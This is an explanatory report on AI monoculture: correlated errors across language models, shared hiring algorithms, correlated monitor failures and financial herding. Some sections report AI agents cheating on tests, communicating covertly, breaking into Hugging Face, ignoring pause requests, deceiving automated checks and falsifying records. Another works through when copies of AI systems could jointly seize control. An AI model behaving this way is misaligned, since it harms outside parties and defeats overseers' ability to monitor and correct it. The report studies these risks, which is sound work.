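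Two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The paper uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

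This measure differs from the failure correlation ρ, which describes how often two models err on the same question. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently, so that both are wrong on 4%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, that is 2.4% of all questions, compared with 1.3% by chance. Someone who used one model to check the other would take these wrong answers as confirmed. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that organisations running several AI agents may mistake such agreement for independent corroboration.

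Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to how often two models agreed on HELM. Accuracy mattered much more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. The best models from rival companies may therefore agree more often than two mediocre models from one company.

A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

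Part of the agreement may have little to do with how developers build models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking an exam also fall for the same ones. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will also agree on an answer marked wrong. The models are now at least eighteen months old, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

### Do all the systems fail the same people?

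If one bank wrongly rejects someone's loan application, they can apply to another, but this won't help if every bank's system makes the same mistake. Bommasani measured how often such shared failures occur by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, two systems that each fail 10% of people would be expected to both fail 1% if their failures were independent. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3, which corresponds to a correlation between their failures (ρ) of about 0.22.

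Bommasani's team first tested the effect of sharing training data. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone in a US census survey had a job or health insurance. In one version the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other from different people in the same survey. Models that shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often, even though error rates were almost the same in both versions.

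Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how often models failed the same people. In one test, models had to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on the photographs failed the same people more often than models based on CLIP, a shared foundation model. The team suspects that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photo collection, which CLIP's much larger training data helped the others avoid. Failures overlapped more when the team left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output than when they retrained the whole model.

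*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems compared on each of eleven data sets of text, speech or faces. On one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. On all eleven data sets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have with independent errors.

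Improvements to one system seldom helped the people whom every system failed. When a company's system became more accurate, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Toups explained in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the researchers could not trace the cause because the companies had not disclosed their training data or underlying models.

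Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists' results on photographs of skin conditions were more alike than those of three AI models. But the AI models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results showed no such difference.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues have since studied real hiring decisions, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like the employer's current staff. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

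Employers occasionally shared a model, but most people who applied for several jobs faced different ones. Those models still relied on largely the same games, and pymetrics reused each applicant's results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each job had independently rejected 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues still found an excess after accounting for differences in rejection rates between jobs. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation.

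When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its hiring models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. But an applicant would have to apply for about 25 jobs to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 fake applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection everywhere was no more common than it would have been if the companies had decided independently. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a shared vendor. The researchers had designed the fake CVs to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately would often agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability,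 so they could not tell how much of the overlap was a shared mistake.

The pymetrics models were also specialised classifiers, which may behave differently from language models that read CVs. Still, the pymetrics models differed from one another. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths (0.80) that US regulators use as a warning line. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, about one in ten clearly fell below that line for Black applicants.

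### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm, as Kleinberg and Raghavan show with a model of two firms that hire in random order. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire if rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

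| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm makes a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, the average value of each firm's hire is 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both rely on their staff. Sharing the algorithm raises the average for whichever firm hires first from 71.4 to 73.6, but lowers the other firm's average from 52.7 to 50.0, because the second firm has no independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

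The loss in this example is tiny, and a slightly better algorithm, one that put the best candidate first 61% of the time, would leave both firms better off than their own staff would. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. They also found that sharing a ranking makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own. A more accurate shared algorithm can therefore make hiring worse, but only under particular conditions.

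### When does sharing help applicants?

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) considers larger markets in which each firm has a fixed number of jobs. A shared algorithm then changes who gets the jobs but hardly changes how many people do. If firms agree about who is best, those applicants get several offers and can take the job they like most, whereas firms that disagree spread their offers more widely and leave each successful applicant fewer to choose from. Applicants as a group can therefore do better under monoculture, although firms hire fewer of the best people.

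*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) addresses the fear that one hiring algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. Once the top candidates have taken jobs, the remaining firms move down the same list. If there are jobs for 90% of candidates, only the bottom 10% go without.

Kim and colleagues simulated both situations with real CVs and 20 language models. In the first simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job. If all the firms used one model, three quarters of the applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants still got none. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% would have got none.

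In the second simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms that each had one opening. The results largely supported Peng and Garg. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. People who applied to all 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as people who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. They made the best hires with the latest models from several companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

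The effect on applicants depends on whether firms apply a fixed standard or keep hiring until they fill their jobs. The pymetrics models used a fixed cut-off score, so an applicant just below it still did not pass when better candidates found work elsewhere.

### Models that cheat at very different rates

Models that make similar mistakes in exams can behave very differently at work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, meaning they satisfy a check without doing the job properly or cross a boundary they should respect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives results for seven of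 the models, including figures reported by Faisal and in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
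| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such different rates limit how strongly two models' failures can correlate. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only in runs where Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated, the correlation between their cheating would be 0.07, because Gemini would cheat in many runs where Astra did not. Two models with similar rates could have a much higher correlation, but the averages do not show whether such models cheat in the same scenarios.

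A model's developer is only a rough guide to how often it cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8% to almost 63%. The rates may also change when agents work together. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it.

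Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated at least once, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted any action that broke the rules of a cybersecurity test or went outside its permitted scope as cheating. Nearly all leading models may therefore be capable of cheating, though their tendency to do so varies widely.

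Whether AI models form a monoculture depends on the trait. Two models may choose the same wrong answer on an exam but differ greatly in how often they delete another team's files.

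## Which failures of shared design carry over to AI?

Two of the mechanisms behind the older failures have already appeared in AI. When developers train a useful trait into a model, they can copy an untested side effect along with it, as seed companies did with Texas cytoplasm. Misbehaviour can also spread between AI systems through messages, much as worms spread between computers. A third failure has no precedent in crops or software, because it would require many systems to recognise the same opportunity and choose when to act on it. Nobody has yet observed AI systems waiting for such an opportunity.

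### A useful trait with an untested side effect

OpenAI trained an unreleased research model to keep working on hard problems for a long time and to collaborate with other copies of itself. Both traits are useful, but they helped cause an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The agents were supposed to collaborate only through an official tool, which let several of them divide up one task. But in May, during training, agents working on separate tasks began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this habit to the collaboration training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then made the problem worse by rewarding some agents that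 had tampered with their surroundings to get the right answer. According to OpenAI's technical report, unauthorised data sharing between agents also rose sharply during one training run. Every copy of the finished model inherited the effects of this training.

Corn breeders could not separate male sterility from susceptibility to race T, because one protein caused both. Persistence and misbehaviour may be easier to separate in AI agents. The longer OpenAI's agents worked, the more likely they were to join in the unauthorised communication. But in preliminary experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software its customers use.

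OpenAI had early warnings, as the seed companies did. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, and the staff decided they did not need to stop it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Copying a model copies all its traits, but a trait can also pass between models through training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A follow-up, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), describes the experiment. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, and names the cat as its favourite animal.

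Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma 3. It occurs mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model, and a simplified calculation shows why sharing a base model could matter.

Suppose the base model has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gives it the trait. For any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

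Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student comes from a different base model, because its parameters do not correspond to the teacher's.

Real training takes many steps, and a student that moves towards the teacher overall may not pick up a particular trait. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who retrain the whole model. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

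Subliminal learning is therefore a weaker form of inheritance than Texas cytoplasm, which passed to every offspring of a mother plant and worked in almost any inbred line. Both easily escape inspection. A developer who searched the training data for mentions of cats would find none to delete. Testing the student's behaviour would work better, but only if the developer knew what to test for. Hooker's 1963 test of Texas cytoplasm missed the danger because race T was absent. A record of which model generated which data would at least show developers where to look.

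### The message board

On 7 and 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models and whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

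Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, although they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Shared design explains much of this. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public. The agents also shared a defective test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

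Agents also had the same ideas independently. A different group had set up another message board five hours before the main one, and two agents separately invented private mailboxes. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because copies of one model were writing to each other.

But sharing a design did not make every copy misbehave. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them joined the message board. Some of the others may have had tasks they could solve, or too little time to find the board.

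The timing of the attack is the best evidence that communication mattered. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were involved until one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, and over 90% were involved within hours of that. The agents' design did not change in that time, but they had all learned of the discovery.

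Most of the agents took up the discovery because it suited their own task. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scoring system as a reason, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited a wish to help their peers. An AI model sorted these reasons, and METR did not have time to check its work closely.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. One agent had paused because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, so copies of one model did not always make the same decision. They were far more uniform in failing to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none of them did.

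Communication and shared design thus multiplied each other's effects, as network links and a shared flaw do in a worm outbreak. Without the message board, most agents would probably never have learned how to attack Hugging Face. Fewer of those that learned would have joined the attack if the agents had been less alike. To measure each contribution, METR would have had to run the same model on the same tasks without a message board, which it could not do because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

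The failure also spread between models that were not identical. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's own systems.

### Were other companies' incidents the same failure?

METR said that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, The Decoder reported. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the Internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

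The companies behind the leading models may have made similar testing errors, rather than built models that all share a dangerous disposition. A model that is told to attack a simulated company, and has an open connection to a real one, can do harm without any unusual tendency to break rules. In that case, the shared component is the way companies run these tests, and changing the model would not remove it.

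Testing errors are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour to be misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI had not accidentally left a connection open for its agents, which had to break through the barriers around them. The timing may also be due to several companies' models becoming good enough at hacking at about the same time.

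Researchers could separate these explanations by putting models from several companies into the same faulty test and then into a corrected one. If all of them broke into outside systems in the faulty test and none did in the corrected one, the error in the test would be the main cause. If some stopped when they found signs of a real target and others continued, the models' dispositions would matter too. Incident reports cannot separate the explanations because they leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong.

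None of these other incidents seems to have triggered the next, so at most they are evidence of a common cause. They are therefore less like the Hugging Face attack than they first appear.

### Choosing when to fail

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems might choose to fail together. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Its developers might have no way to tell it apart from a system that simply did what they wanted.

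An AI system that seeks influence does best by being useful as long as people can replace systems that misbehave. Christiano worried about what would happen once people depended so heavily on automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. An influence-seeking system might then gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. He expected the breakdown to start at a time of weakness, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would push others into conditions unlike any in their training, where they would start to fail too.

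That last step is ordinary coupling and could happen even if no system sought influence. The timing, however, has no precedent. Texas cytoplasm was as susceptible to race T in 1965 as in 1970, and a test with that fungus would have shown this in either year. A system that behaved well until people could no longer recover would pass every earlier test, so its good record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

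Critics replied that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police each other. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. In China's warlord era, however, many military commanders seized power for themselves without needing a strong agreement to act together.

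Similarity affects how confident each system can be about what the others will do. Suppose ten systems could take control if at least eight of them acted together. A system gains 1 unit by joining a successful attempt and loses 9 by joining a failed one, because people then shut it down. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If each of the other nine joins independently with a probability of 80%, the chance that at least seven of them join is 74%, so it is better to stay out. But if all ten are copies that reach the same decision from the same evidence, each can expect the others to do whatever it does, which removes most of the risk of joining.

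In practice, copies of a model rarely have the same evidence. One may be checking invoices while another writes software under different instructions, and both may be unaware that a good opportunity has come. Systems from different developers may have conflicting goals, so that one gains nothing from another's success. Less capable systems may not understand the opportunity.

The July incident supports both sides. The agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, even though coordination should have been easy because nearly all of them were copies of one model with similar tasks and a way to communicate. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scoring system, which an argument based on self-interest would not predict.

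The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of what Christiano described. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they acted as soon as they could instead of waiting for people to become vulnerable. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from humans, although they often tried to deceive automatic checks.

Christiano's account is also hard to test because it does not specify which systems would have to fail or how people would lose the ability to recover. He thought it more likely than not that people would solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

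### Easier to correct than a crop, harder to oversee

Investigators can inspect AI models in ways that plant scientists could not inspect corn. OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and many openly discussed cheating. OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads such reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

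Developers can also test thousands of copies of a model in the same situation in a day, changing one detail at a time, whereas corn breeders had to wait for plants to grow. Such testing helps only if it includes the relevant hazard, and it would not expose a system that could recognise tests and behave well in them.

Another advantage of AI is that a developer can correct failures centrally. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the one responsible. Seed companies could not withdraw a trillion corn plants already in the ground. Even so, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. The research model was also easy to withdraw because only a few staff used it. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR's investigation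 did not cover whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products in other ways, for instance by generating training data.

AI systems are harder to oversee than crops because they can interfere with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had created false records by disguising what they were doing. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

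AI systems also take part in their own oversight, which creates a problem that investigators of the corn blight did not face. METR had far too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

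Using several safeguards does not automatically solve this problem. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layers of protection work only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1% of those actions. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and the second monitor catches less than half of what the first misses instead of nine-tenths. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches, or on a closely related one, may well have a correlation that high, though nobody knows the figure for the models involved in July.

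## Could AI systems in financial markets sell together?

AI systems could sell together if many institutions relied on similar models, and experiments suggest that language models often react similarly to the same information. In one laboratory study, however, language models followed other traders less often than people did. Nobody appears to have documented a real market fall caused by similar AI systems, and regulators know little about which models firms depend on.

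### Similar models and faster decisions

*Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020) describes ways AI could contribute to a financial crisis. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was especially concerned about shared data. He wrote that models trained on the same data sets were "likely to generate highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023).

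Jon Danielsson, who warned about shared risk limits before 2008, is now also concerned about speed. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), explain that when a shock hits, a bank can hold its investments or sell them, and the better choice depends on what other banks do. If most of them are going to sell, the bank does better by selling first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

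An AI system can make this choice faster than a person, so Danielsson expects future crises to develop in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. If the systems hold or buy, they will steady the market. If they are copies of a few models, they are more likely to make the same choice, whichever it is.

Danielsson also expects most central banks and supervisors to use the same few models as the firms they oversee, because they cannot afford to build their own. A supervisor is supposed to notice dangers that no single firm can see. If its model has the same blind spot as the firms' models, the supervisor may miss the danger and take the agreement between the models as confirmation that there is none.

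### Three reasons to sell at once

Suppose twenty banks own the same bond and use copies of one model to judge whether the bond is safe. If the model wrongly rates it unsafe, they may all sell. A bank with a different model might keep the bond or buy more, so variety among models could reduce the risk of the banks all selling together.

Using different models helps less if the banks have the same risk limit. The models may disagree about the bond's prospects, but a value-at-risk limit can still force all the banks to sell. To avoid this, the banks would need to have different limits or stay further below them.

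Banks may also depend on the same supplier. *Model Monoculture Risk* (2026) points out that an outage, a faulty update or a security problem at one cloud or AI company could affect many firms whose own models had passed every check. A faulty update might make them sell. An outage is more likely to stop them trading, but this could still deepen a fall in prices, because some of them would have been buyers. Market-makers may have had this effect when they withdrew in August 2007.

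Data companies can be shared suppliers too. Gensler's example was Intercontinental Exchange, which came to dominate the American mortgage-data business by buying three other companies. Two banks with unrelated models could receive the same wrong figures from it.

### A herding experiment

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests whether language models do this. It repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, with four models in place of 32 finance professionals.

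In one version, an asset starts at a price of 50. There is a 15% chance that an event has changed its value to 0 or 100, with equal probability. If so, nearly all traders know that an event has occurred, and each of them gets a private signal about the new value that is right 70% of the time. They take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and can see what earlier traders did. A market-maker, who does not know whether there has been an event, raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale.

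The professionals bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 51% of their decisions, and followed the crowd in about 6%. The models acted on their own signals in 97% of decisions and never followed the crowd. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

But ignoring the crowd cost the models money. In one round, earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price had reached 62. One model overlooked the other traders' information. It calculated that a bad signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, which made the asset worth 30 on average, so it chose to sell.

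An informed trader knows that 95% of the other traders are informed too, while the rest buy, sell or do nothing at random. If informed traders follow their signals, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by

(0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05/3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05/3) ≈ 2.26

One sale cancels one purchase, leaving three purchases. These raise the odds from even to about 11.5 to 1, and the trader's own bad signal lowers them to about 4.9 to 1. The asset is therefore worth about 83 on average, so the trader should buy at 62 despite the bad signal.

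Following the crowd was the more profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions. A financial firm would probably adjust its models to follow the crowd in those cases. In a later version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave the models guidance on maximising profit. The models then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. The models' reluctance to herd may therefore not persist in commercial use.

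### Agreeing without copying

Even models that never herd can make the same trade, because they may interpret the same information in the same way. Hansen and Lee gave the traders private signals and did not study the effects of a model monoculture. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference response to their paper, Liu questioned what would count as private information in a real market, since almost everything an AI model sees is public.

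Ten traders who read the same public report and interpret it the same way will make the same mistake, even though none of them has looked at what the others are doing.

Another of Hansen and Lee's tests produced a shared mistake of this kind. They used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, the reverse of the usual Western association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. The colours made little difference to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this particular flaw may disappear as models improve.

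But better models may agree more in other ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, more accurate models chose the same wrong exam answers more often, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar pattern in trading. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers, including Andrew Lo, subtracted the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remainder was still correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

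Buying models from several companies would therefore remove only part of the risk. The unexplained part of one model's trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models reduced this, but never below about 0.010. The evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

The same researchers also simulated a market in one asset, replacing random traders with copies of a single model. With sound information, more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. Every trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42%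 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades did so when they were false.

The false comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the simulation partly measured how readily models follow instructions. Nobody ran the same test on people, who also fall for false news. Danielsson recalls that in 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and announced that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until the hoax was exposed.

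### Markets with one model or several

To find out whether sharing a model makes a market less stable, researchers have to compare markets that share one with markets that do not. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did this with another experiment first run on people. Six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

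The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's value based on its dividends. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a mistaken forecast that everyone shares turns out to be nearly correct.

When all six traders used the same model, the outcome was almost always the same across runs. Of the fifteen models tested, four produced a bubble every time and ten never did. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

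They then built a market from six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs. Some of the steadier models changed their behaviour when others began to follow rising prices. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of a bubble-forming model. It learned to predict their forecasts and earned more than they did, but made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini earned less and made the swings smaller.

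In this experiment, sharing a model made the market more predictable but not necessarily less stable. A regulator who tested the shared model beforehand would have known whether to expect a bubble, but testing the six models separately would not have revealed how they behaved together. Saxena and colleagues studied only one six-model mixture in this way, and another might have produced a more stable market.

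### Runs on simulated banks

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank with fifteen depositors to test the effects of coupling between AI agents. The bank can survive if enough depositors leave their money in. If many withdraw, it must sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for those who wait. The depositors could not communicate and saw only their own position and the bank's overall condition.

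Fu and colleagues ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77% of runs, including every run with four of the models. When depositors could form a coalition and commit to staying, the failure rate fell to 26%. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals had begun to prompt more withdrawals.

In each simulation, all the depositors used the same model. Fu and colleagues did not try a mixture of models or compare the models with people, so the result shows that AI depositors can cause a bank run, but not that sharing a model makes one more likely. Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that it could either fail or survive. Bank runs can also happen quickly without AI. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

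### What regulators know

Financial firms already use AI widely, but few public figures show how many trades depend on it. Danielsson says that some of the largest users within banks are the treasury departments, which manage cash and borrowing. Fu and colleagues mention an AI adviser from the Chinese company Ant Group that recommends investments to tens of millions of people. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study of ChatGPT outages, which found that investors rely on ChatGPT enough to affect trading decisions and market outcomes. These examples don't show what share of trading depends on any one model.

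Official bodies take the risk of correlated trading seriously but do not claim that it has already caused a crisis. According to Hansen and Lee, the International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report listed herding among the most commonly cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. They also cite a 2025 report in which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the concern that dependence on a few AI providers could make firms act alike. In late 2025 a Federal Reserve official said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

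In 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how to monitor AI in finance. *Model Monoculture Risk* reports that the board named dependence on outside suppliers and correlated markets as weaknesses to watch, and acknowledged gaps in the data. Banks often get AI as part of a service they buy, so it may not appear on their own lists of models. Regulators face much the same difficulty as the companies that did not know their software contained Log4j.

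### Has it happened yet?

Researchers most readily cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses it as an example of similar algorithms acting together, and says it briefly erased nearly $1 trillion. But the algorithms of 2010 were not foundation models. The official American inquiry found that a single large automated sale set off the crash and that other automated traders then added to the selling. The crash is good evidence that fast programs can amplify a fall, but only weak evidence about firms that share an AI model.

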